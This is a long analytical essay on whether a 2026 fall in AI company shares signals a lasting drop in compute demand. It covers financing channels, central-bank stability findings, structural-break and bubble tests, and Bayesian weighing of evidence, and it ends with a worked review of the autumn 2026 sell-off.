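Suppose a company is truly worth $50 billion, but impatient sellers have pushed its market value down to $30 billion, and it wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to buy chips. The new shareholders get a quarter of the company (10 out of 40). If the chips will bring in cash worth $12 billion, the company becomes worth $62 billion. The old shareholders' three quarters are then worth $46.5 billion, less than the $50 billion they started with, so managers who act for them will cancel a good project. Selling shares to invest helps the old shareholders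 only if

W > I × V/P

where I is the cost of the investment, W what it is worth, V the company's true value without it and P its market value. Here the chips would have to be worth $16.7 billion. If the sellers had been right and the company really was worth $30 billion, V/P would be 1 and the project would go ahead. So a price that is too low deters good investment, while a low price that is correct doesn't, at least for companies that have no other source of money.

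Share losses can also spread to bonds. Colliander (2026) notes in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that investment funds have started buying AI companies' bonds as well as their shares. A fund that loses money on the shares and faces withdrawals may have to sell the bonds, which widens credit spreads.

Wider spreads matter less for chips than for buildings. If a neocloud borrows $40,000 towards each chip and repays it in equal yearly instalments over four years, a rise in the interest rate from 8% to 12% raises the instalment by 9%, from $12,077 to $13,169. The increase is about 12 cents for every hour of the year, which is small compared with the almost $9 an hour that a B200 rents for. On a 25-year loan for a building, a rise from 6% to 8% raises the payment by 20%. A neocloud is therefore more likely to stop buying chips because lenders turn it down than because they charge more.

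### Chips as collateral

Lenders turn borrowers down more often when their collateral loses value. Suppose a neocloud's chips would sell for $10 billion and it has borrowed $7 billion against them, the full 70% its lenders allow. If the resale value drops by a fifth, the limit falls to $5.6 billion. A neocloud with no spare cash would have to sell $4.7 billion of its chips, well over half of them, and repay debt with the proceeds to get back to 70%. If several do this at once, resale prices drop further and other borrowers exceed their limits too.

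The chips keep running under new owners, so compute use needn't fall. But used chips compete with new ones, and Nvidia loses orders. Many loans are safer than the one in this example, because lenders rely on a large customer's promise to pay rent as well as on the chips. A fall in share prices would trigger the spiral only if it first lowered rents or left too few buyers with money for used chips.

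The best evidence on how collateral values affect investment comes from real estate. In *The Collateral Channel* (2012), Chaney, Sraer and Thesmar found that listed American companies invested about 6 cents more for each $1 increase in the value of their real estate. The effect could be considerably larger for neoclouds, because chips lose value much faster than land and their resale market is young.

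Chip makers often guarantee lenders a minimum resale value for chips, according to 第一财经's summary of the Federal Reserve's November stability report. This protects the lender and can stop the spiral. But the chip maker has to pay out when chip prices are low, which is probably when its own sales are weak, and it may then refuse to guarantee the next loan.

### Suppliers and boards

A chip maker that invests in its customers loses sales if it stops investing. Suppose it puts a fraction s of its sales back into customers, who spend it all on its chips, and customers also spend R on its chips from other sources. Its sales are then R/(1 − s). If it cuts s from 20% to 5%, its sales fall 16% with R unchanged.

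A lower share price doesn't force a chip maker with plenty of cash to cut its investments in customers. But those investments lose value in the same slump, and its shareholders may object to more of them. The slump can also lower reported profits at Alphabet and Amazon, which count changes in the value of their Anthropic stakes as income. Writing down those stakes takes no cash out of either company, so it would affect spending only by making their boards more cautious.

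Companies sometimes cut investment after their shares fall, even when they have the money. In October 2022 Meta announced plans for $34–39 billion of capital investment in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. It spent about $28 billion. Meta attributed much of the cut to a new data-centre design and was also cutting costs more widely, so the share price was at most one cause. The cut was temporary, as spending rose to about $39 billion in 2024.

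Managers may also treat the share price as information. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* (2007), found that investment follows the share price more closely at companies whose prices contain more private information. This is sensible, but it means forced selling can mislead a board into thinking investors know something bad about demand.

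### How strongly share prices move investment

In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler tested the idea behind the share-issue example. They ranked American companies by how much each probably depended on issuing new shares, ranking companies higher if they had little cash, low cash flow, low dividends and a lot of debt. Investment by the most dependent fifth responded almost three times as strongly to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

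Share prices also rise when a company's prospects improve, which would raise investment even if mispricing had no effect. *Real Effects of Stock Underpricing* (Hau and Lai, 2013) comes closer to isolating the effect of mispricing by studying forced sales during the 2007–2009 crisis. Funds that had lost money on bank shares had to sell their other shares, including those of companies with no connection to banking. Those companies then invested less and employed fewer people than similar ones, particularly if they were short of money. *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault, Frésard and Matray, 2019) reports that companies also invest less when forced selling lowers their competitors' share prices.

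Two studies give good reason to doubt that the effect is large. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found in 1990 that share returns explained little about a company's investment once they allowed for its sales and cash flow. Wardlaw (2020) showed that the standard measure of forced selling by funds, which much of the later research uses, accidentally included the share's own return. Correcting the mistake removed most of the apparent price pressure. The finding that companies dependent on outside money react more doesn't rely on this measure, and it is the most useful one for AI, where that dependence varies enormously.

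### What the ECB found

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026 describes an industry that has quickly become more dependent on borrowing. Most hyperscalers now have negative free cash flow. They have issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States this year and now rival financial companies as the largest issuers. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić discussed the same risks two days before the review was published, in his speech *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). According to Colliander's report of the speech, *ECB varnar* (2026), investment by the big American technology companies could reach $5.5 trillion by 2030.

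Other forecasts differ partly because they cover different companies and years. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) gives S&P's figure of more than $7 trillion for six companies from 2025 to 2030. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports projected spending by five companies of nearly $800 billion this year and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, which adds up to about $4.8 trillion.

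The ECB also estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, lists the eight: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. Typically a hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that someone else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. American accounting rules don't count a lease as a liability until the building comes into use. For example, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture that built Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, so Meta's balance sheet didn't show the full debt. The project's bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%.

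Counts of these commitments vary widely. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven companies in leases that haven't started, contracts that customers must pay whether or not they use the service, and guarantees of resale values. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* cites an estimate by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of $1.65 trillion at five companies, eight times the level about four years earlier. The ECB's total probably counts some computing twice. Anthropic's commitments, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, include contracts with cloud companies in the same sample, and those companies have leased buildings to serve Anthropic.

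*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the ECB's review, lists features that resemble the run-up to the 2008 crisis, including commitments that work like debt, circular financing, and credit ratings that may be too generous. Hyperscalers' bonds yield more than those of other companies with the same rating, especially at long maturities. The loans also often outlast the chips they pay for. A company that buys $10 billion of chips with a ten-year bond and needs new chips after five years has to find another $10 billion while it still owes the first.

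According to the box, the quick move to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles", though the ECB doesn't call AI a bubble. In its downside case, earnings disappoint, the debt gradually appears on the hyperscalers' balance sheets, and their credit ratings get worse. Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup, which in December 2007 took on $49 billion of assets from vehicles it had kept off its books. The comparison is loose because Citigroup was trying to prevent a sudden collapse, while a hyperscaler's lease goes onto its books on schedule when the building opens. The danger is that earnings won't have grown enough by then to cover the rent.

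Other evidence in the two central banks' reports is more reassuring. Euro-area banks' share of bad loans was at a record low of 2.2% in September, and the Federal Reserve found spreads on American corporate bonds still below their long-run median. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in financing AI, so serious losses could still reduce lending.

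The wider spreads on hyperscalers' bonds aren't clear evidence of weaker compute demand either. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), wrote to members of the European Parliament on 6 November that the hyperscalers' large bond sales had raised the companies' borrowing costs. According to the Federal Reserve, debt for advanced computing made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies this year, up from less than 6% in 2023. Investors who already own a lot of these bonds may want a higher yield to buy more, even if they expect the data centres to be full.

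### Who depends on outside money

Hyperscalers still pay for most of their spending with cash from their own operations. The gap projected for this year in EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) is about 12% of the nearly $800 billion of spending in Ma's report, if both cover the same five companies. Their operations would then bring in about $707 billion. If that cash grew by 15% next year while spending rose to $1 trillion, the gap would double to about $190 billion.

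| Company | Cash | Outside money in late 2026 | Likely effect of a long slump in its shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Free cash flow still positive | Sold $25 billion of bonds | Little, unless the board chooses to cut |
| Alphabet | Free cash flow more negative in the third quarter | Needs savings or new money to cover the gap | Slower growth in spending |
| Meta | Plans to keep spending heavily | Plans to raise $95 billion from shares | Gives up more of the company for the same money |
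| Neoclouds | Borrow to buy chips | Borrowing costs have soared | Cancelled or smaller chip orders |
| Anthropic | Positive cash flow in the first half | Sought up to $64.4 billion from its listing | Fewer new compute contracts |

Most of these figures come from Ma, and the size of Anthropic's planned share sale comes from The Brussels Times' *The rush towards AI could prove costly for investors, ECB warns* (2026). Even the full $64.4 billion would cover only about a twelfth of Anthropic's compute commitments, so it has to pay the rest from revenue or from money it raises later. OpenAI's position is harder to judge from outside, but its private investors will offer less for its shares if Anthropic's fall.

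Big companies haven't yet cut their spending plans in response to falling share prices. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever, after it reported its cash flow and kept its spending plans. Amazon and Meta also kept theirs, and Microsoft announced that its spending would accelerate. One reason to expect a slow response is that companies can't easily get out of existing contracts, such as leases. Any cuts will come first in projects without contracts.

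A rough calculation shows how much of a fall in AI shares could be justified by the drop in compute use that the fall itself causes. Suppose each 1% fall in the shares lowers long-run compute use by a%, and each 1% fall in use lowers the shares' value by b%. If impatient selling takes 20% off the price, the total fall is 20/(1 − ab)%, and a fraction ab of it reflects a real loss of value. If a 30% fall in shares permanently halved the hyperscalers' outside funding, their spending would drop about 6%, so a is about 0.2. If b is 1, the total fall is then 25%, a fifth of which is justified. For a neocloud that borrows most of the cost of its chips, a could be close to 1, and most of the fall in its shares could be justified.

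### Could scarcer capital lengthen the boom?

Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, thinks that tighter money is "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". He argues that if capital is harder to get, companies will allocate it more carefully and be less likely to overbuild. He expects hyperscalers to keep their access to finance because they have strong balance sheets, and he thinks further scares could be buying opportunities. He sees three kinds of limit on the boom: investors' doubts about returns and the supply of capital, shortages of electricity, and political opposition to data centres. He concedes that shares could fall much further if these limits tighten, because AI now drives so much of America's profits and growth.

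In the overbuilding example from the previous section, buyers who expected another boom ordered 70, 105 and then 1.5 units of compute in successive years. If cautious lenders had capped orders at 70 a year, buyers would have ordered 70, 70 and 29.5. They would still have had all the compute they needed, and the chip maker would have avoided a near-total collapse in orders. But if demand had grown as fast as buyers expected, the cap would have left them 16% short in the second year. So whether scarce capital is healthy depends on whether the plans it stops were too optimistic.

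Economists at Oxford Economics think a slower buildout would have another benefit. It would reduce demand for chips and other parts, which would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. If that lowered the discount rate by half a percentage point, the hypothetical firm in the earlier valuation example would be worth about 11% more.

Yardeni assumes that scarce capital stops the worst projects first. The research on share prices and investment suggests that it stops projects at companies that need outside money. A neocloud with every chip rented might lose its loan while a hyperscaler overbuilds with its own cash. A company with enough cash can also stay in the kind of investment race described in the BIS working paper, even when its shares fall. Scarcer capital would then mostly shift construction to richer companies and reduce the total less than Yardeni hopes.

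Lending decisions provide the best evidence. If lenders keep financing data centres that have reliable tenants and refuse those without any, Yardeni is probably right that money is going to better projects. If operators with full data centres can't borrow either, the lack of credit is stopping useful construction. Later, the share of chips in use will also help. If it stays high and orders slow gently, the caution probably prevented a glut.

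The same comparison between companies helps to separate a shortage of money from a fall in demand. If neoclouds cut their orders while Microsoft keeps building, the cause is more likely to be finance. If Microsoft also cuts and cites weak customer demand, finance can't be the main explanation. A shortage of money among builders should also push compute rents up. Falling rents could mean either that customers need less compute or that model developers have lost their funding. If users keep paying the developers more while the developers rent less compute, the cause is lost funding.

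### Delayed building and lost use

When companies struggle to raise money, they usually delay building data centres. Once share prices or lenders' confidence recover, they can place the chip orders they had postponed, and computing use can return to its earlier trend. Even if a builder goes bankrupt, its data centres can pass to new owners, as the networks of bankrupt telecom companies did.

However, a brief funding shortage can cause a much longer delay. A developer that misses a payment on a site may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection. If the wait for power is three years, six months without money could delay the building by three years or more.

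A fall in compute demand is more likely to last when outside funding was paying for the computing, as it does for model developers whose revenue from customers doesn't cover their computing bills. If their investors were too optimistic about AI, and a fall in share prices ends that optimism, the developers have no reason to expect the funding to return. Short-term investors may have started the fall in that case, but any demand forecast that relied on the funding was already too high.

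## Testing for a structural break and weighing the evidence

An analyst who has collected rents, spending and orders since a fall still has to decide whether a weak figure is noise or a structural break, which is a lasting change in the level or growth path of a series. Explanation B is that long-run compute use has had such a break. Statistical tests work well for breaks that happened years ago, but they can't establish much about one that may have begun last month.

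### Comparing growth before and after a date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for someone who already knows when the change would have happened. Fit one average to the whole series and add up the squared errors, S. Then fit separate averages before and after the date, which leave squared errors S₀ and S₁. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would produce. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, gives the statistic as

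W = T × (S − S₀ − S₁)/(S₀ + S₁)

where T is the number of observations.

Suppose spending on compute grew by 20, 10, 18, 12, 20, 10, 12 and 18% in eight successive quarters, and by 3, 13, 5 and 11% in the four quarters after AI shares fell. Average growth was 15% before the fall and 8% after it. The squared errors add up to 335 with one average for all 12 quarters and 204 with a separate average for each period, so W is 7.7. When the break date is known, chance produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this slowdown looks like a break.

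But this looks like a break only if the analyst chose the date in advance. Someone who tries every date and keeps the largest W will get high values more often, even from pure noise. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much higher the threshold has to be in that case. For a single average it is nearly 9, so the W for the same 12 quarters is too low to indicate a break.

Andrews's search normally does not look for a break in the first or last 15% of the observations, because an average of very few quarters is erratic. When van Norden simulated series with no break and let the search run to within 5% of the end, false alarms at the 1% level more than doubled. In a ten-year quarterly series, the 15% rule means the search cannot find a break in the latest year and a half, the period that matters after a fall in share prices.

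The thresholds are also reliable only for long series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched for a break in a forecasting model of American GDP, using data from 1960 to 2011. According to the standard tables, a result as large as the one he found would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In his simulations of data with no break, a result that large occurred about 11% of the time.

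Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search from one break to several. Their method picks the dates that minimise the total squared error, then tests whether adding another date would reduce that error by more than chance would. A pause in chip buying, for example, produces two breaks, one down and one back up. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that a test for a single break can miss such a pair when growth returns to where it began. Telling one break from two matters here because explanation B requires a drop that lasts.

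Someone who gets a new figure every quarter can instead keep a running check with CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up the forecast errors as they arrive. If the forecast was 15% and growth comes in at 3, 13, 5 and 11%, the running total goes to −12, −14, −24 and −28 percentage points. Errors around a correct forecast mostly cancel, so a total that keeps moving one way and passes a limit set in advance is a warning. CUSUM needs no break date, but Casini and Perron include it among the tests that can lose power as breaks get larger. A large break makes the whole series look noisy, which makes the break harder to detect.

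All these tests compare a series with its own past, whereas explanation B is about compute use relative to a forecast. Use can't grow 15% a quarter forever, so a test on raw growth will eventually find a break that everyone expected. It is better to test the gap between actual growth and a forecast published before shares fell.

### How long a break takes to show

Suppose quarterly growth has averaged 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of quarters fall between 10% and 20%. The average of n quarters has a standard deviation of 5/√n. A drop of δ points stands out at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 of those standard deviations, which takes

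n = (1.96 × 5/δ)² quarters

A lasting drop in growth to 8% takes about two quarters to detect, while a drop to 12% takes about eleven. If growth fell on 1 October 2026, the larger drop would be detectable in companies' results by about May 2027 and the smaller one in the summer of 2029. By then, the smaller drop would have left the series 25% below its old path.

This arithmetic overstates how quickly the method works. The analyst has only a 50% chance of detecting the drop to 8% after two quarters, or the drop to 12% after eleven, because noise is as likely to hide a drop as to exaggerate it. An 80% chance requires four quarters for the drop to 8% and 22 for the drop to 12%.

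The formula also assumes that the analyst knows the old average and the break date. If the old average is estimated from the 16 quarters since ChatGPT appeared, it is uncertain by more than a percentage point. Detecting the drop to 8% then takes three quarters, and detecting the drop to 12% takes about eight years. If the analyst must also search for the break date, detection takes about 1.8 times as many quarters at the 1% level, because Hansen's threshold for a search is 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a known date.

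Monthly figures hardly speed up detection, though they spare the analyst the wait for company reports. If each month's noise is independent, a standard deviation of 5 points a quarter is about 2.9 points a month, but the drop from 15% to 8% is only about 2.3 points a month, so it still takes about six months to stand out. A steadier series would help far more, since halving the standard deviation cuts the detection time by three-quarters.

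American productivity is a good example, partly because the cause was also a new technology. Many economists now date the pickup in productivity growth to about 1995. Van Norden's literature review cites a remark by Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen that, as late as 1998, economists using standard statistical tests would still have attributed the rise to the business cycle. Professional forecasters hardly changed their long-run estimates until 1999.

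Andrews later designed a test for breaks near the end of a series, and van Norden simulated how it would perform on Canadian productivity. The test had an even chance of detecting a doubling of productivity growth after about six quarters, but took about five years to have the same chance of detecting a 50% rise. Data revisions can also remove evidence of a break. Tests on the figures available at the time gave strong evidence of a change in early 1999, until a revision of Canadian GDP in May 2002 removed all sign of it.

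Testing many series makes false alarms likely. The earlier table of demand indicators has eleven rows. If none of them had a break and each independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in any round of testing.

### What the bubble test detects

Reports on AI shares often cite a different test, which the econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015. The PSY test uses only prices. It asks whether a price, usually in logarithms, rises faster the higher it gets:

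Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the price, Δyₜ its latest change and εₜ noise (the full version adds terms for recent changes). If β is zero, the next change doesn't depend on how high the price is. If β is above zero, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets, which econometricians call explosive. An explosive spell followed by a crash can look ordinary over the whole period, so the test repeats the calculation over many windows with different start and end dates and keeps the largest statistic.

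Researchers who applied such tests to AI shares disagree. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in six of the seven biggest technology companies between December 2022 and January 2025. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, argue that older versions of the test wrongly flag volatile prices as explosive. Over 2022–2026, a 2011 version flagged 11 of the 12 companies they studied, while their own version, which allows for changing volatility, flagged six. They found an explosive episode in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024, and others in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron that began in autumn 2025 and were continuing when their data ended. They found none in the Nasdaq as a whole.

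A more basic objection is that profits can be explosive too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for a while and then matured. The PSY test, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, gave them in 93–100% of the simulations. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the part of the Nasdaq's price that productivity, patents and IT investment explain, they found no explosive growth in the remainder for 2020–2025. This is much weaker evidence than the simulations, because a boom in share prices can raise IT investment, so subtracting the part that investment explains could remove part of a bubble, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

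Even a perfect bubble test would not show whether demand for computing had changed. A finding that AI shares were too expensive in June would fit explanation B, but it would fit equally well with prices that had run too high while forecasts of compute use stayed the same. The end of an explosive episode is no better as evidence of a change in demand. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's episode to September 2024, and the company's quarterly sales have more than tripled since. Explosive prices also occur in assets that have little to do with computing. Late in 2025, BIS researchers found that gold was in explosive territory along with the S&P 500, according to Informist's *BIS paper says gold in bubble territory may see sharp correction*.

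### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

In the first months, an analyst has a handful of weak clues and no decisive test. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. Let p be the chance of a break before a clue arrives, a the probability of seeing that clue if there has been a break, and b its probability if there hasn't. The new chance is

p × a/(p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the chance of a lasting break in demand starts at 25%, roughly what past falls suggest if telecoms was the only lasting break among about four independent cases. The other probabilities here are invented. The first clue is that rental prices are still rising, which has a probability of 0.2 if there is a break and 0.7 if there isn't. Of 100 falls like this one, 25 would involve a break, and rents would still be rising in 5 of those and in 52.5 of the other 75. A break is therefore behind 5 of the 57.5 falls with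 rising rents, so the chance drops to about 9%.

Then a large buyer of compute misses its revenue target, which has a probability of 0.6 if there is a break and 0.3 if there isn't. This raises the chance of a break to 16%. The order of the two clues doesn't affect the result.

The ratio of a to b determines how much a clue changes the estimate, and it depends on timing. In the first two weeks after a fall, rents might still be rising in half of the cases with a break, because customers haven't had time to return chips. With 0.5 in place of 0.2, rising rents lower the chance of a break only to 19%, and the missed target then raises it to 32%. A slow-moving indicator is therefore very weak evidence early on, even if it becomes important later.

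The starting chance matters as much. The original two clues lower a starting chance of 10% to 6%, and one of 50% to 36%. Published probabilities of an AI bubble are a poor substitute for a carefully chosen starting chance of a break in compute use, because they are about share prices. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that economists at London Business School and Cambridge put the probability of an AI bubble in September at 97%, using an index of the language in about 170 years of *The Economist*. Two other models in the same study gave about 40%, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026).

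The study is more useful as a caution about b. Journalists in its sample implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7% of the time, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). A warning that appears in most quiet years is nearly as probable without a break as with one, so it should barely change the estimate.

### Counting the same clue twice

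The rule assumes that each new clue adds something the earlier ones didn't contain. If memory prices are also still rising, and the analyst again uses probabilities of 0.2 under a break and 0.7 otherwise, the chance of a break falls from 16% to 5%. But rents and memory prices are rising largely because of the same orders for AI servers. Given that rents are rising, the probability that memory prices are rising too might be 0.8 under a break and 0.9 otherwise, and the chance of a break then falls only to about 14%. Someone who started at 25% and treated five related price rises as independent would arrive at less than 0.1%, which is far too much confidence to draw from one shortage of chips.

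Bad news can be overcounted in the same way. For example, a model developer might miss a target, after which shares in its cloud supplier fall, the supplier's borrowing costs rise, and a chip maker that sells to the supplier lowers its guidance. All four events come from one customer's bad quarter, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence.

Checklists often weigh evidence without using probabilities. Lango (2026), in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, found seven of 13 warning signals active in mid-November and concluded that the boom was late in its cycle but hadn't peaked. This count gives every signal the same weight, regardless of how often each occurs in ordinary years or how many respond to the same event, so seven out of 13 can't be read as a 54% probability.

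### The procedure in order

1. State the claim precisely enough to be wrong, for example that compute use in 2031 will be at least 20% below the forecasts of September 2026.
2. Set the starting chance from past falls, before reading the explanations for this one.
3. Work out what the price fall implies, and subtract what bond yields, credit spreads and other long-duration shares can account for. If little remains, lower forecasts of compute use are not needed to explain the fall.
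4. For each indicator, write down the figure that the old forecast implies. Then write down how probable a better or worse figure would be with and without a break, given how long ago the fall began.
5. Put indicators that share a cause into one group, and take one clue from each group.
6. Apply Bayes' rule, and repeat it with a higher and a lower starting chance.
7. Calculate when a formal test could first detect a break of the size that matters. Fix the break date now and run the test then, on forecast errors.
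8. Compare the result with the cost of each mistake.

Comparing the losses from each possible mistake can matter more than estimating the probability of a break more precisely. Suppose signing a data-centre lease would lose a firm $100 million if there has been a break, and waiting would cost it $20 million if there hasn't. Signing is the better choice only if the probability of a break is below about 17%. At 16% the decision is close, and a slightly higher starting probability would reverse it. If the firm can pay to postpone the decision until the larger kind of break would be detectable, that may be better than either signing or waiting without that option.

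### Common errors

Choosing the start date after seeing the data can make random variation look like a decline. If 12 quarterly figures vary randomly around an average of 15%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest is typically about 23%. An analyst who starts from that quarter will usually see an apparent drop of about 8 points in the next one, though nothing has changed. The day AI shares peaked is an acceptable start date for testing compute figures, unlike the best quarter for chip orders, because nobody chose it by looking at those figures.

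A rebound is weaker evidence against a structural break than shareholders tend to assume, because prices often recover for a while even when the bad news is real. The Nasdaq Composite rose about 45% between September 2001 and early January 2002, then fell to a new low in October 2002. If a strong rebound has a 50% chance of happening after a break and a 70% chance otherwise, seeing one lowers the probability of a break from 16% to 12%.

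Record sales don't prove that demand has held up, because today's sales fill earlier orders. Cisco's sales reached a record in the quarter before its slump. New orders, cancellations and contract lengths are more useful because they reflect customers' current decisions.

One mistake is letting your own holdings set the starting chance. Someone who owns Nvidia shares may feel that 5% is reasonable, while someone who has bet against them may prefer 60%. The two clues in the example would leave them at 3% and 46%, and both would believe they had taken the evidence into account. The owner would need five independent pieces of bad news, each twice as probable under a break as without one, before thinking a break more likely than not. It helps to write the starting chance down before a fall, or to have someone with no position choose it. A cloud company's planners face the same problem because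 their budgets depend on the answer.

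## The sell-off of autumn 2026, worked through

The claim to test is that compute use in 2031 will be at least 20% below what forecasters expected in September 2026. The starting probability is again 25%, with 10% and 50% as alternatives. The evidence runs to 4 December, about two months after AI shares began their steepest fall.

### From the October record to 4 December

Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October, around the time its value reached $5.7 trillion. Later that month, hedge funds sold as many AI shares, on balance, in five trading days as they had bought since the start of 2025, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*. Chip shares lost 15.6% in October, while the S&P 500 lost less than 1%. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October after it reported its cash flow.

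The Dow rose 3% on 4 November, the day after midterm elections that gave Democrats control of Congress. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day drop since the tariff announcement of April 2025, and Nvidia fell 9.3%. Stanciuc links the selling to voters' support for limits on data centres. South Korea's main share index dropped 8.8% the next day, which triggered a trading halt.

Prices then steadied for a week. The Nasdaq Composite ended 13 November about 3% above its close on 5 November, although Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia on the 12th amid a personal scandal. The next week was the worst of the sell-off, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 10% and Nvidia 23%. Nvidia reported record sales on Tuesday 17 November, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday. On Friday Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator,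 was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Nvidia's value fell from about $3.5 trillion on Thursday evening to close to $3 trillion a day later, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售，纳指重挫5%* (2026), a Chinese market report. The S&P 500 closed at 6,910, more than 11% below its October record.

*Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November and that the S&P 500 then had its largest weekly gain in more than a year. By 1 December the index was 5.3% below its record, and Nvidia's shares were about 34% below theirs (Associated Press, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, 2026).

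The recovery stalled on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. An hour before the close, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, was up 15% at one point that day in Tokyo but finished down 7%.

### Causes that came too late to start the fall

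Journalists gave six main causes: Treasury yields near 5% with more Federal Reserve rate rises to come, Huang's resignation, Anthropic's share sale, the votes against data centres, negative cash flow at the hyperscalers, and doubts about AI revenue. Chip shares had lost 15.6% before the elections, Huang's resignation and Anthropic's first day of trading. Investors could have anticipated the votes and the share sale, but probably not the resignation.

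Huang's return lets us estimate how much his exit mattered. Nvidia's shares were 48% below their peak at the low, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*, and still 34% below it a week after he came back. His absence therefore can't explain the remaining 34%, some of which may reflect the reported accounting review and questions about Nvidia chips that reached China.

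*英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅* (楚楚, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale came to about $119.5 billion, including $93.5 billion of listed shares and $26 billion that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google bought privately. Some buyers probably sold other AI shares to pay for it. But the companies in the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion of value that week, according to Croucher, more than 30 times the size of the sale. The sale may also have raised expected compute use, because Anthropic will spend much of its share of the proceeds on computing.

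The votes against data centres are harder to classify. Share prices on 5 November don't show whether investors feared limits on building or weaker demand. Companies that sell new equipment fell further than companies that already own data centres. AMD lost 17.3% and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%. Fear of limits on building would produce this ranking, but so would an expectation that those four would buy fewer chips for lack of customers. Rental prices distinguish the two explanations better, and they rose in November. Economists at Oxford Economics, whom Ma quotes, thought a nationwide pause unlikely and expected state and local governments to matter more, so most of the effect on compute use is probably delay.

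Negative cash flow was the most likely trigger for the fall in Alphabet's shares. Alphabet said it would keep spending heavily on data centres, which is bad for its shareholders if the returns disappoint but good for chip orders. A fall for that reason isn't evidence of lower demand for computing.

### What interest rates can explain

Damodaran put the Treasury yield at 5.29% at the start of October. On 20 November, the day of the low, the ten-year yield was 4.92%. If the invented firm's discount rate had fallen by the same amount, from 10% to 9.63%, its value would have risen by about 8%. Interest rates should therefore have pushed AI shares up between the peak and the low, so they explain none of the fall.

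Daily changes lead to the same conclusion. The last column applies the change in the yield to the invented firm.

| Day | AI shares | Ten-year yield | Effect on the invented firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November | Nvidia −9.3% | 4.90% to 4.84% | +1% |
| 20 November | Nvidia −14% | 5.04% to 4.92% | +2% |
| 1 December | Nvidia +2.7%, AMD about +8% | 4.93% to 5.05% | −2% |
| 4 December | Nvidia down more than 7% | 5.07% to 5.01% | +1% |

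Bond yields fell on each of the three bad days, a sign that investors were worried about growth or looking for safety, although a weak jobs report also pushed yields down on 4 December. Expected Federal Reserve interest-rate rises don't change this interpretation, because bond prices already reflect a rise that nearly everyone expects. Traders put the chance of a December rise at 100% before 20 November and at 91% afterwards.

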